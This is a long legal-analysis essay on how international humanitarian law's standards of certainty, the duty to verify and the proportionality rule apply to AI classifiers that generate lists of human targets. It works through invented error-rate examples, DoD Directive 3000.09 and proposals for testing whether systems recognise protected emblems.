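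Under the British manual of 2004, commanders first assess the information from all available sources and treat a person as a civilian only if "substantial doubt" remains. Even then, the rule does not override their duty to protect their troops or preserve the military situation. An American commander instead starts from a presumption of civilian status and needs information to overcome it. Neither manual gives a percentage, so a 10% chance of error could be acceptable under both. NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine includes a presumption of civilian status for objects but not for people.

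Soldiers have often worked with "positive identification", an apparently firmer standard. American forces adopted it for ground combat in Afghanistan and Iraq and defined it as "reasonable certainty" that the target is legitimate. In *Know Your Enemy* (2019), a study of intelligence standards in targeting, Marchant reports that soldiers in Iraq in 2003 had to refer the decision to a higher commander if they could not reach this level. Israel also used "reasonable certainty" for attacks on people and objects in Gaza in 2014. For counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones, the Obama administration in 2013 required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatants would be killed or injured.

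Experts interpret these phrases very differently. Marchant cites Michael Adams and Ryan Goodman, who think "reasonable certainty" could mean something close to proof beyond reasonable doubt. Another military lawyer, Marc Warren, thought "positive identification" suggested a precision that conventional forces could not routinely achieve.

Marchant argues that the use of "reasonable certainty" could show that states are developing a higher standard than the treaty requires. Schmitt and Schauss, writing earlier, did not regard the use of "positive identification" as evidence of a legal requirement. They pointed out that armed forces also use the term for policy rules stricter than the law, and that the word "positive" misleadingly suggests a fixed threshold. American practice supports them, because a government that demands reasonable certainty in one campaign and near certainty in another probably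 doesn't regard either as the level the law requires everywhere.

### Proposals for a firmer standard

Even if existing law contains no fixed threshold, adopting one could still be a good idea. Corn (2012) argues in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component* that commanders need a clearer idea of how much information makes an attack reasonable. The ICRC's commentary, for instance, prohibits attacks on civilian buildings in combat areas unless it is "certain" that they contain enemy fighters or military objects, but it doesn't explain how much information certainty requires.

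Corn's model is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. American courts require more evidence for an arrest than for a brief search for weapons, because an arrest intrudes further on a person's rights. Corn proposes a similar scale for attacks, with more evidence required when the kind of target is less likely, at the outset, to be lawful.

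| Proposed target | Information required | Equivalent in American law |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy military personnel, equipment or facilities | Some specific facts, combined with military experience | Reasonable suspicion |
| Apparently civilian property or places | A fair probability that the place has military significance | Probable cause |
| Apparent civilian in an area of active combat | More likely than not that the person is taking a direct part in hostilities | Preponderance of the evidence |
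| Apparent civilian outside the conflict area | Evidence that clearly excludes other reasonable explanations | Clear and convincing evidence |

Corn's "more likely than not" standard would matter in practice for a long target list. In the invented territory with 20,000 fighters among a million adults, 62% of the people on the middle-threshold list were fighters. But about 60% of the people the force added when it lowered the threshold from strict to middle were not fighters. If the force had no other evidence against those it added, the standard would exclude them as a group, even though the list as a whole would pass.

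However, the standard would permit attacks on people who had a 45% chance of being civilians. It is also unclear in some cases which standard applies. Corn regards members of organised armed groups as presumptively lawful targets, like soldiers, but membership is often what the classifier has to establish. If a force assumed that everyone on the list was a member, it could use the lowest standard of evidence to prove that they were. To avoid this circularity, the force would have to treat people without uniforms or other clear signs of military status as apparent civilians.

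Schmitt and Schauss think their approach is closer to existing law than Corn's fixed tiers. They also discuss a proposal by the legal scholar Adil Haque, who combines a minimum level of certainty with a sliding scale. Haque argues that an attacker always needs a reasonable belief that the person is a lawful target. The evidence for this must clearly outweigh the evidence against it and be reliable enough to support a belief. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises quickly as the target becomes less dangerous, because Haque considers killing an innocent person worse than failing to stop someone who may kill one.

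Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque brings in ideas from outside the law. But to use their own inequality, commanders must put a value on a civilian killed by mistake, and the law doesn't supply one. Their approach therefore also depends on moral judgments, which it leaves unstated.

The existing law can also be read more strictly. In 2003 the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. The trial judges held that nobody may attack a person when it is "not reasonable to believe", in the attacker's circumstances, that the person is a combatant. Schmitt cites this ruling in the 2023 Articles of War post as support for a contextual standard, because the judges referred to the attacker's circumstances.

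But the judges' test concerns a belief about status, and a senior commander's value does not make it any more likely that the man in the window is the commander. On a strict reading of Galić, military value could justify acting quickly on a reasonable belief but could not make a weak belief reasonable. Schmitt and Schauss would require less evidence when the target's military value is higher.

The ICRC's commentary on Article 50 also supports a stricter reading. It concludes that attackers should consider people who have committed no hostile act, but whose status seems doubtful, to be civilians until more information is available. Many people whom a classifier would flag because of their phone use and contacts fit this description. The ICRC's later study of customary law is more flexible. It rules out automatically attacking "anyone who might appear dubious" but allows an attack if a careful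 assessment finds sufficient indications to justify it.

### Two strikes at 90%

Suppose a force is considering two attacks, and the evidence about identity gives each target a 90% chance of being lawful. The first target is a crew that appears about to fire rockets at a town. The second is a man asleep at home, whom a classifier has identified as a junior member of an armed group.

At 90% certainty, Schmitt and Schauss's inequality permits an attack if the desired effect is worth more than one-ninth of the harm of a mistaken killing. Stopping the rockets could save many lives, so the first attack easily meets this condition. The rockets may also land before anyone can complete further checks. A reasonable commander could attack, even though one in ten such attacks would kill people who were not a rocket crew.

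Killing the sleeping man would achieve much less, especially if the group could replace him within days. It is unclear whether that gain would outweigh one-ninth of the harm of killing a civilian. Schmitt and Schauss write only that an attack on a lower-level fighter "might not be justified" at a degree of uncertainty that would be acceptable in an attack to disrupt enemy command. Two honest commanders could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same man.

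The duty to verify separates the two cases more clearly. If the man will probably still be at home tomorrow, the force may have time to watch the house or find out who uses the phone, and if it does, it should do so before attacking, whatever value it places on his death. Under the ICRC's reading, even if the classifier is right that he belongs to the group, he is a civilian if his role in it does not involve fighting.

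Corn's scale would probably permit both attacks in an area of active combat, because 90% is well above "more likely than not". Haque's approach might prohibit the second, because in Schmitt and Schauss's account of it, an attacker might need near certainty before killing a member who performs only minor administrative tasks. A numerical standard is therefore not always stricter than one without a number.

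In practice, the same classifier score would rarely leave the same doubt in both cases. Suppose each target has a calibrated score of 90, which gives odds of 9 to 1 that the target is lawful. A drone then films the first group setting up what looks like a launcher. If a real crew is 20 times as likely as other people to be seen doing this, and the classifier hadn't already used this information, the odds rise to 180 to 1, a probability of more than 99%. Fighters and civilians both sleep at home, so watching the second man sleep leaves his probability at 90%. Some of the apparent difference between the two attacks comes from this extra evidence rather than from the value of the targets.

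### Analysts' confidence and classifier scores

Commanders usually receive intelligence assessments in words, which can be as easy to misread as a score. According to Voss, American analysts use separate terms for how likely something is and how confident they are in their assessment, although they sometimes mix the two. "Likely" includes events with a probability of only 55%. An analyst might also judge that a man is very likely a fighter but have low confidence in that judgment, for example because the only source is an untested informant.

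A classifier's score expresses likelihood at best. Two men could both score 90 even if one score rests on a year of phone records and the other on a week of them. US intelligence standards also require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. A score includes none of this, so someone has to provide it separately.

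The legal phrase "reasonably certain" matches no step on the analysts' scale. Voss notes that the Pentagon recognised in 2022 that its operations and intelligence staffs used different terms for certainty, and that it called for common ones. Until the staffs share terms, a commander might take "likely" to mean reasonable certainty when the analyst meant 55%.

Uncertainty can also disappear as information moves up the chain of command. Voss describes a "best guess" bias, in which analysts faced with evidence of uncertain accuracy tend to accept or reject it completely. If an analyst treats a score of 90 as a yes, the commander may never hear about the remaining 10% uncertainty. A commander could also count the same evidence twice by treating the score and the analyst's assessment as independent, when the analyst relied mainly on the score.

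### Can a standard without numbers rule out a system?

Trumbull imagines an autonomous drone that looks too inaccurate to use. It correctly identifies armoured vehicles 99% of the time but mistakes one in ten school buses for armoured vehicles. In an area with ten armoured vehicles and 100 school buses, it would attack about ten of each if it encountered them all. In an area with no school buses, it would attack no buses. The test figures are the same in both places, so they are not enough by themselves to determine whether using the drone is lawful.

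Trumbull's Articles of War post therefore suggests that the operator could send the drone only at night, when children are unlikely to be on the buses, and program it to stay at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are usually parked. The distance limit reduces the chance of hitting a bus. The time limit reduces the number of people who would die if the drone hit one, but even an empty bus is a civilian object.

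Operators have fewer ways to limit the harm from errors when a classifier identifies people rather than objects. They can narrow the area or raise the threshold, which may reduce the number of people wrongly listed. But they can't avoid civilian deaths by choosing when to attack, as they might by waiting until a bus is empty, because a successful attack on a wrongly listed person kills a civilian at any time of day.

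The contextual standard can exclude the worst systems. If 86% of the names on a list are wrong, as in the invented territory with only 2,000 fighters, no reasonable commander could attack a person merely for being on it. Analysts could still use the list as a source of leads. The standard gives much less guidance about a list on which 10% or 20% of the names are wrong, because the answer depends on who the targets are and what else the force knows about them.

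Defenders of the standard can reply that a numerical threshold would create its own problems. If the law allowed attacks at 90%, forces might stop investigating once a score reached 90, even when they had time to continue. They could also reach the required figure by counting more members of an armed group as lawful targets. Defenders can add that commanders must apply proportionality even though it has no numerical threshold either.

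The argument against a single legal threshold also counts against using a single classifier score as the cutoff for every target. If a force lists everyone who scores above 90, it requires the same level of certainty for a junior courier as for a senior commander. If less important targets require more certainty, the force needs a higher threshold for them or further evidence about each one. The score doesn't reflect the importance of the target or the urgency of the attack, so someone has to assess both before each strike.

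This takes time, and a force that adopts a classifier to produce targets faster may be reluctant to slow down. A maximum error rate would at least be easy to check before the force used the system, if it could measure the rate reliably. Governments can set such a limit as policy without accepting that the law requires it. The United States did this with its "near certainty" standard, though in words rather than as a number.

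## The view that error rates belong in the duty to verify targets

Wolf asks whether the force could have lowered the list's error rate, whereas a commander who asks whether 90% certainty is enough takes that rate as given. Wolf places the error rate under the duty in Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I to do everything feasible to verify a target, and he argues that this duty begins long before an officer looks at a name.

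Earlier writers mostly treated verification as the job of the person who approves the target. They asked how much time that person has and how readily people trust the software. Israel has responded to press reports by saying that, in its wider targeting process, its forces verify targets as they would without a decision-support system. Wolf agrees that the human reviewer is central, but he looks for precautions that don't depend on them. In his view, the most detailed earlier discussion of such precautions was Andersin's *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (2025), which focuses on facial recognition.

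### Where the errors arise

The process starts with legal qualification, when the force decides which person or class of people it may lawfully attack. American forces, for example, sometimes declare an armed group hostile, after which soldiers may use deadly force against members once they have positively identified them. A mistake at this stage affects the whole target list. If lawyers wrongly decide that a group's bookkeepers are lawful targets, even a perfect classifier will identify them as targets. Wolf sees few signs that states use AI for this decision, so the duty to verify targets applies here as it would in any attack.

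The force then chooses how to sort individuals into targets and non-targets. Analysts might do it slowly by hand, or more quickly with software. If the manual method makes fewer mistakes, choosing it is a possible precaution, although the same staff will get through fewer names. Wolf adds that software isn't inherently less accurate than people. If the classifier makes fewer mistakes than the analysts, using it is a possible precaution for the same reason.

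After that, developers choose the features, and the software applies them to the data. He separates two causes of error here. The features may be faulty, so that a civilian shows all of them. The software may also malfunction and flag someone who doesn't show them, which better features won't prevent.

A human operator then confirms or rejects each proposed target. The operator can look at some of the same data and judge whether the proposal seems right, or check something the software didn't use. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace a complex calculation in the time military operations usually allow. According to disputed press reports about Lavender, operators checked only that the person was male. That check adds new information, but it can catch a wrongly proposed target only if the person is a woman.

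"Detection rate" is his term for the share of wrong proposals that the operator catches. Suppose the operators who review the commander's 100 names catch six of the ten wrong ones and mistakenly reject five of the 90 fighters. The list shrinks to 89 names, four of them wrong. The review has spared six people, but it has also removed five fighters from the list and taken up the operators' time.

Finally, the force has to identify and locate the person, perhaps by recognising faces on surveillance cameras and tracking phones. If 90% of the names on the list are right and the force finds the right person 95% of the time, about 86 attacks in 100 will reach a correctly listed fighter. A stricter standard for matching faces would reduce mistaken matches but also miss more of the people the force is looking for.

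### Why the duty covers every stage

Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the objectives. Legal commentaries usually illustrate this duty with questions of legal status, such as whether a particular bridge is a military objective. Wolf argues that the duty would achieve little if it covered only legal status and not the identification of the target during the attack. He imagines a force that investigates a factory thoroughly and correctly concludes that it is a military objective. To protect the pilots, commanders then order the attack from so high that the crews can't distinguish the factory from similar civilian ones nearby, and they bomb the wrong building.

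He also cites the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. The committee said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about potential targets, and must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. The duty to verify targets therefore covers the system that supplies the information as well as the moment of attack.

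His main argument, though, is based on the purpose of the rule. If Article 57 exists to stop forces from attacking civilians by mistake, it should apply wherever a precaution can make such mistakes less likely. This is persuasive for identification, which takes place during the attack. It is harder to apply to an engineer who chose the features a year earlier, because they were not planning an attack. A narrower reading avoids this difficulty by placing the duty on the planners. Since they decide to rely on the classifier, they have to find out how it works and whether a better option is available.

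### What the law requires of a proxy feature

Wolf doesn't think classifiers should be rejected because they rely on proxy features, since soldiers also rely on a proxy whenever they recognise an enemy by his uniform. In his view, the principle of distinction requires a strong enough correlation between the proxy, or combination of proxies, and the legally decisive fact.

He asks how strong a match is enough but gives no percentage. He mostly treats this as a question of feasibility, in which the force has to consider whether it could demand a closer match without too great a military disadvantage.

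The strength of a proxy also depends on where the force uses it. Wolf gives the example of training data in which most targets belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. The software may learn to treat ethnicity, or the styles of dress that go with it, as a sign that someone is a target. If the force then uses the software where civilians belong to the same group as the targets, it may flag many civilians. A planner who knows only how well the features worked in the training data has therefore not verified much.

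Some features should count strongly against an attack. A complete classifier would need such features for members of enemy forces whom the law protects, including medical personnel and people who have surrendered.

### Measurement as the first precaution

Wolf considers measuring the error rate the first possible precaution for a force that relies on proxies. Measurement doesn't spare anyone by itself, but the force needs the error rate to judge whether the method distinguishes well enough to be lawful at all and, if it does, to work out how many people a further precaution would spare. A commander who doesn't know whether two or 20 of the 100 names are wrong can't tell what another day of checking would achieve.

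The relevant error rate must also account for the mistakes that human operators catch. A classifier that proposes ten wrong names in 100 is less dangerous if the operators catch eight of them than if they catch one, so the force also has to measure the share of wrong names that operators catch.

A force could take a random sample from a trial list and investigate each person thoroughly. If it investigates 100 people and finds that ten are not lawful targets, the true share of wrong names on the list is probably between about 5% and 18%. If it investigates 400 and finds 40, the range narrows to about 7–13%. The extra 300 investigations take analysts away from other military work, so the force can argue about how many are feasible.

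### Weighing lives against military cost

Few rules of the law of armed conflict let a force argue that compliance is too burdensome. As Wolf points out, a state can't justify deliberately attacking a civilian object by saying that sparing it would have been too great a burden. The duty to verify is different because it requires only what is feasible. Wolf considers a precaution feasible if its benefit outweighs its burdens. He measures the benefit by the number of civilians the precaution saves from death or injury. The burdens include slower operations, more staff and equipment, greater danger to the force's own troops and fewer successful attacks on real targets.

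He illustrates this with a more complex set of features that would halve the error rate but take longer to compute. On a list of 1,000 proposed targets, the change would remove 100 wrong names if two in ten are wrong, but only five if one in 100 is. If it delayed the attacks by two days either way, the law could require the delay for the inaccurate classifier but not for the accurate one, depending on what the force would lose in those two days.

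The same weighing applies to Wolf's rule that lists only people who show every feature. Of the people it lists, 99% are fighters, but it misses half of all fighters. In the invented territory with 20,000 fighters, it would list 10,000 of them and about 100 other people. Suppose a looser rule lists 16,000 fighters, but only 90% of the people on its list are fighters, so it also lists about 1,780 others. The force has to decide whether keeping nearly 1,700 people off the list is worth missing 6,000 more fighters. Wolf says that a commander must quantify and balance these factors, but he doesn't say how much of one should be traded for the other.

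He also warns that this balance may differ from the one used in proportionality, where harm is unlawful only if it is excessive. Under his test, the commander decides which consideration outweighs the other. In close cases this may require less of a force than Schmitt and Schauss's test, which still requires a precaution when its drawbacks slightly outweigh its benefits.

### Two meanings of "false positives"

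These calculations depend on what the error rate measures. Wolf formally defines his "rate of false positives" as the false-positive rate, but his examples of two in ten and one in 100, and the 99% rule, all use false discovery rates.

Under his formal definition, an error rate of one in 100 could be disastrous. At that rate, the classifier with 80% recall in the invented territory lists 9,800 people who are not fighters. Halving the rate would remove 4,900 of them, or about 190 of every 1,000 names on the original list. A commander who mistook the 1% for a false discovery rate would expect halving it to remove only five names per 1,000, and might decide that the precaution wasn't worth a two-day delay.

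The 99% rule would change just as much if its 1% error were a false-positive rate. It would then list 10,000 fighters and 9,800 other people, so about half of those listed would not be fighters.

The choice of measure can also change which precaution looks best. The table uses invented figures to compare three changes to the classifier with 80% recall. In the last row, the force decides that 20,000 junior members of the group are also lawful targets, and the classifier finds them as easily as the others.

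| Change | Targets listed | Wrong names | False-positive rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 16,000 | 9,800 | 1% | 38% |
| Use better features | 16,000 | 4,900 | 0.5% | 23% |
| Search only the district where half the fighters live | 8,000 | 400 | 1% | 5% |
| Count junior members as lawful targets | 32,000 | 9,600 | 1% | 23% |

Searching only the district takes 9,400 wrong names off the list but does not lower the false-positive rate. Counting junior members as targets lowers the false discovery rate as much as using better features does, but it spares nobody. The number of wrong names falls by 200 only because the force now counts 200 junior members who were already on the list as correct.

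Wolf himself defines the benefit as a number of people, which avoids both mistakes. A planner comparing precautions should therefore hold the legal definition of a target constant and estimate how many people who are not lawful targets would remain on the list after each precaution.

### Legal reviews and tests before use

A force makes many of these choices before it uses the classifier in any attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare would be unlawful to use in some or all circumstances when they develop, acquire or adopt them. Reviewers could reject a poor set of features or require a test on the population the force intends to score.

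It is less clear whether Article 36 covers software that only proposes targets, since the software doesn't fire anything. Wolf describes classification by proxy features as part of a "method of warfare". If that is right, a state that adopts such a method has to review it. States outside the Protocol have no treaty duty to do so. According to *JUSTICE*, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, the United States carries out weapons reviews anyway, but Israel does not.

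*DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), which sets the US Department of Defense's rules for weapons with autonomous functions, requires realistic tests and a legal review, followed by monitoring once the weapon is in use. If the operational environment changes, the monitoring should show whether the weapon needs further tests. For a targeting classifier, such a change could be a wave of displacement or a fall in the number of fighters, either of which can raise the share of flagged names that are wrong.

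However, the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It covers weapon systems that use autonomy to point out potential targets to an operator, so a sensor on an armed drone that highlights vehicles would probably fall under it, but a separate program that turns phone records into a list of names might not. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the government should treat target-selecting software as a weapon system in its own right. The Department of Defense's *Manual 5000.101* (2024) may partly fill the gap, because it sets procedures for operationally testing "artificial intelligence-enabled" systems as well as autonomous ones.

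Even where the directive applies, it sets no maximum error rate. It asks developers to minimise failures, and defines this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An under secretary oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive contains no figures. Its definition of an unintended engagement also fits classification errors badly, because it refers to force against people whom commanders or operators did not intend to target. A commander who approves an attack on a man whom the classifier wrongly listed did intend to target him.

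In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. He also gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods for national security AI. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the latest public one.

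Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the order, concerned that a hurried revision could weaken testing and endanger civilians and American troops. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by recommendations from decision-support systems, a question that would matter little if the directive continued to exclude such systems. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, was less worried and told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change.

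NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's position that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully. Wolf could accept that, but it leaves open what those people must know about the software's errors before they rely on it.

### Testing for protected emblems

*A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published by Just Security in 2026, proposes mandatory testing for whether a model fails to recognise the red cross, red crescent and red crystal. These emblems mark people and objects that the law protects, and deliberately attacking those who bear them is a war crime. Military training data consist mostly of combat and lawful targets, so a model may never have learned to recognise the emblems. Aid workers can also resemble fighters in the data, because they travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, use guarded compounds and stay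 in contact with armed groups to avoid being attacked.

According to Just Security, the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers. Just Security proposes pass/fail tests that a system would fail if it recommended a strike when a protected emblem was present. Under the proposal, senior commanders would also have to confirm, before deployment, that the system takes account of local aid organisations and civilian conditions, and the ICRC would set up a working group on training data and standards.

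In Wolf's terms, the emblem is a negative feature. It is a promising place to start because developers can test for it without first settling who belongs to an armed group. They can show the system images of marked ambulances and count how often it recommends an attack.

A pass/fail test still needs an accepted level of error. If a system recommends no strikes in 300 test images with emblems, its true failure rate could be about 1%. To show that the rate is probably below 0.1%, it would have to pass about 3,000 tests without a failure, and the test images would need to resemble what the sensors will record through smoke and at night.

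The test would also miss many errors. A classifier that works only on phone records has no images to search for emblems, so it would need something else, such as a list of phones used by medical staff. Many aid organisations use their own logos. The World Central Kitchen convoy that Israel struck in April 2024 was visibly marked, but an algorithm tested only on the three emblems might not have recognised it. Just Security mentions the strike without attributing it to software, and accepts that recognising emblems won't end civilian harm.

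Enemy fighters might illegally use the emblems to protect themselves. The proposed test would not make them immune, since it restricts only what the software recommends. Analysts could still investigate a suspicious ambulance and give the commander other evidence.

### Speed, ignorance and the missing floor

Critics can object that the feasibility standard lets a force accept more civilian deaths in order to attack faster. *JUSTICE* warns that the rapid production of target suggestions may fall short of the duty to use all feasible means to avoid harming civilians. Suppose a team of analysts can check ten names a day. If staff propose ten names a day by hand, checking them all causes no delay. If a classifier proposes 100 a day, 90 must wait, and the force can count the delayed attacks as a military disadvantage. The classifier has made verification look less feasible without making the names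 more reliable.

Wolf's stages provide a partial reply. The number of analysts is part of the choice of method, so a force that could have trained more of them can't treat the shortage as fixed. The delay also has a larger humanitarian benefit when the list is longer. If 10% of the names are wrong, the 90 people waiting include about nine who are not lawful targets. But Wolf allows the force to count extra staff as a cost, and his test doesn't determine how many delayed attacks outweigh nine lives.

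A force may also prefer not to measure its error rate. Without a figure, nobody can show that a further precaution would have saved many people, and commanders can honestly say they knew of no problem. Because measurement comes first in Wolf's account, a force that could have measured the rate and chose not to has already failed to do everything feasible, whatever the rate would have been. Trumbull's test, which holds commanders to what they reasonably should have known, leads to the same result.

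Outsiders would struggle to enforce this. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies Directive 3000.09. Just Security calls on Congress to require the Pentagon to disclose which targeting algorithms played a part in incidents of civilian harm, including those used only for decision support. These reports would reveal some failures, but outsiders couldn't calculate an error rate from them unless the Pentagon also disclosed how many targets the algorithms had proposed and how many proved correct.

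The most serious difficulty is that the duty to verify sets no minimum accuracy. A force could test its classifier, improve the features and give its analysts all the time it can spare, and still find that 30% of the names on its list are wrong. It would have complied with the duty, because it would have done everything feasible. A poorly equipped force could comply with an even less accurate list, because fewer precautions are feasible for it.

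Wolf answers that a force may skip an extra precaution because of its military burden only if the attack would meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality without it. A force that can't meet those standards must not attack, however hard it has tried. He adds that an extremely high error rate may make the method indiscriminate if the operators don't correct it.

That answer leaves the minimum standard to other rules without saying how high it should be. An error rate of 30% is bad but perhaps not extreme, and he gives no figure for when the proxies become too weak to satisfy the rule of distinction. The doubt rule could help, since it concerns the individual person and doesn't depend on the force's resources, but he does not develop it.

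Proportionality may also fail to restrict the use of such a list, because it is unclear whether commanders must count the expected deaths of wrongly listed people as incidental civilian harm. If only bystanders count, a strike on a wrongly listed man alone in a field would pass the proportionality test even though he is a civilian.

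## The view that the chance of misidentification belongs in proportionality

If a strike targets a man alone in a field, and he was chosen from a list on which one name in ten is a civilian's, the strike has a 10% chance of killing a civilian. On the view that the chance of misidentification belongs in proportionality, a planner who knows this must count it as expected harm and also lower the expected military advantage, because killing a civilian by mistake brings none.

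### The calculation

Let q be the probability that the target is lawful, b the expected number of bystander deaths, and A the advantage of killing the target if he is lawful. Assume that the strike kills him and that b is the same whoever he is. He is a civilian with probability 1 − q, which gives:

expected civilian deaths = b + (1 − q)

expected advantage = q × A

Suppose q is 0.9 and the target is driving on an empty road, where b is 0.2. A planner who ignores misidentification expects 0.2 civilian deaths for an advantage of A. One who includes it expects 0.3 civilian deaths for an advantage of 0.9A, or 0.33 deaths per unit of advantage. Including misidentification raises the expected harm per unit of advantage by two thirds, mostly because the 0.1 chance that the target is a civilian increases expected deaths by half.

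Now suppose the target is in a block of flats at night and b is 15. Press reports, which Israel disputes, describe similar limits for some strikes in Gaza. The planner expects 15.1 civilian deaths for an advantage of 0.9A, or 16.8 deaths per unit of advantage, an increase of about 12%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the smaller advantage, because the extra 0.1 deaths is small compared with 15.

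The lower percentage is misleading, because in ten such strikes the one mistake kills 16 civilians (the misidentified man and 15 of his neighbours) for no advantage. Including misidentification adds about 1.8 deaths per unit of advantage in the block of flats and 0.13 on the road.

The number of bystanders may also depend on whether the identification is right. A fighter might sleep in a hideout, while a wrongly listed man sleeps at home with his family. If a correct strike would kill two bystanders on average, and a mistaken one would kill six plus the misidentified man, expected civilian deaths at q = 0.9 are 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 7, or 2.5.

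### Is the target's death "incidental"?

The proportionality rule covers "incidental loss of civilian life". The main legal objection to this view is that someone killed as the target of an attack is not an incidental victim of it, so the chance that he is a civilian belongs under distinction. According to *Disproportionate Confusion About Proportionality*, from the American national security think tank JINSA, judging an attack's proportionality presupposes that the attacker directed it at a lawful military objective. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), an American military briefing, defines collateral damage as harm to people and objects that are "not the intended target", which also excludes a person killed as the target.

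Schmitt and Schauss accept the part of the calculation that lowers the expected advantage to account for possible misidentification. Their proportionality test leaves out the target's own possible death, which they weigh when deciding whether he may be attacked at all. In the notation used here, they compare b with q × A.

Proponents of this view find support in the case of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general tried by the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal over the shelling of towns in 1995. The prosecution argued that the advantage of an attack is the target's value relative to the likelihood of destroying it, and that the weight of civilian harm also depends on its likelihood. The argument concerned inaccurate artillery rather than inaccurate intelligence, and it comes from a party's brief in a case that ended in acquittal. But its reasoning about expected advantage applies easily to misidentification,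 since neither a shell that misses a barracks nor a missile that kills the wrong man produces any military advantage.

The table compares the two versions by expected civilian deaths per unit of expected advantage, with A set to 1. The 60% columns correspond to the heavily watched district in the earlier example, where 40% of the names were wrong.

| Expected bystander deaths (b) | Misidentification ignored | q = 90%: advantage reduced | q = 90%: target's death also counted | q = 60%: advantage reduced | q = 60%: target's death also counted |
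|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 15 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 25 | 25.7 |

The meaning of "incidental" therefore matters a great deal when the targeted man is alone in a field, but very little when he is in a crowded building. Neighbours killed in a mistaken strike are incidental victims on any reading, because nobody aimed at them. Even a lawyer who accepts the objection has to count their deaths, and if the man was a civilian, there is no military advantage to weigh against them.

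A supporter of the broader count can also reply that "incidental" means unintended, and that the attacker never intended to kill a civilian. This reply is less convincing because the attacker did intend to kill that particular man and was wrong only about who he was. By contrast, a gunner whose shell drifts into a house didn't intend to hit anyone there.

A better argument starts from what happens if nobody counts the man's death. Suppose distinction requires a fixed level of certainty and 90% is enough. The man then qualifies as a target, and the 10% chance that he is a civilian has no further effect on the distinction judgment. If that chance is left out of proportionality too, it affects the legality of the attack only through the duty to verify, which is satisfied once no further check is feasible.

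Schmitt and Schauss avoid this gap because their first test weighs the harm of a mistake against the value of the target. But dividing the harm between two tests can permit an attack that a single test would prohibit. Suppose a civilian death counts as 1, the expected advantage is worth 0.12 on the same scale, and harm is excessive once it is more than three times the advantage. (The law contains no such multiple.) At q = 0.9, the expected harm from misidentification is 0.1, which is less than 0.12, so the attack passes the first test. If the harm to bystanders, b, is 0.3, it is 2.5 times the advantage, so the attack also passes the second. Together the two harms come to 0.4, which is 3.3 times the advantage, so a single test would prohibit the attack.

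### Is a 10% chance of death "expected"?

Even if the target's death can count as incidental, a planner might not "expect" it when its chance is one in ten. The treaty's negotiators replaced "create a risk of" with "expected to cause". The rapporteur could not explain the difference, but Schmitt and Schauss think the final wording requires more certainty.

In Harvard's manual on air and missile warfare, "expected" and "anticipated" mean more likely than not. On that reading, a planner who is 90% sure that a man is a lawful target counts the full military advantage of killing him and gives no weight to the 10% chance that he is a civilian. The planner would do the same at 60%. Below 50%, the planner would count the man's death as civilian harm and count no advantage. Improving the classifier's precision from 60% to 99% would therefore not change the proportionality judgment.

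If the death of a misidentified target counted as incidental, Schmitt and Schauss's reasons for counting unlikely bystander deaths would apply equally to him. It is hard to see why a 10% chance of killing a neighbour should count when a 10% chance that the target himself is innocent does not.

However, moving the whole question into proportionality could allow attacks on people who are probably civilians. Suppose a man has a 20% chance of being an enemy commander, no bystanders are near him, and killing the commander would be worth 20 civilian deaths. The calculation sets 0.8 expected civilian deaths against an expected advantage worth four, so the harm isn't excessive. Distinction and the doubt rule therefore have to exclude him before the planner does the calculation. If the planner does it only for people who have passed those tests, the calculation can rule out more attacks but can't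 justify any that the tests prohibit.

### The ethics of killing under uncertainty

Moral philosophers have asked more directly whether a large benefit can justify a greater risk of killing an innocent person. Haque's sliding scale allows this within limits. Schmitt and Schauss summarise his example of a soldier who sees three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents, Haque's highest level of certainty. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, the soldier need only be "reasonably confident". If they seem about to attack substantially more people, the soldier needs only a reasonable belief, but may never attack on less.

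The scale rests on Haque's view that killing is worse than letting die, and a calculation like the one for Schmitt and Schauss's inequality shows how this works. Suppose killing an innocent person is k times as bad as failing to prevent a death, and a real fighter would go on to kill n people. Attacking does less expected wrong than holding fire if:

q > k ÷ (k + n)

If killing were no worse than letting die and the fighter would kill one person, the soldier would need to be more than 50% certain. If killing were nine times as bad as letting die, the threshold would be 90%, or 75% for a fighter who would kill three people. For a fighter who would kill 81, it would be 10%, which is why Haque needs a minimum level of belief as well as a sliding scale. Haque describes his levels in words, and the numbers here are invented.

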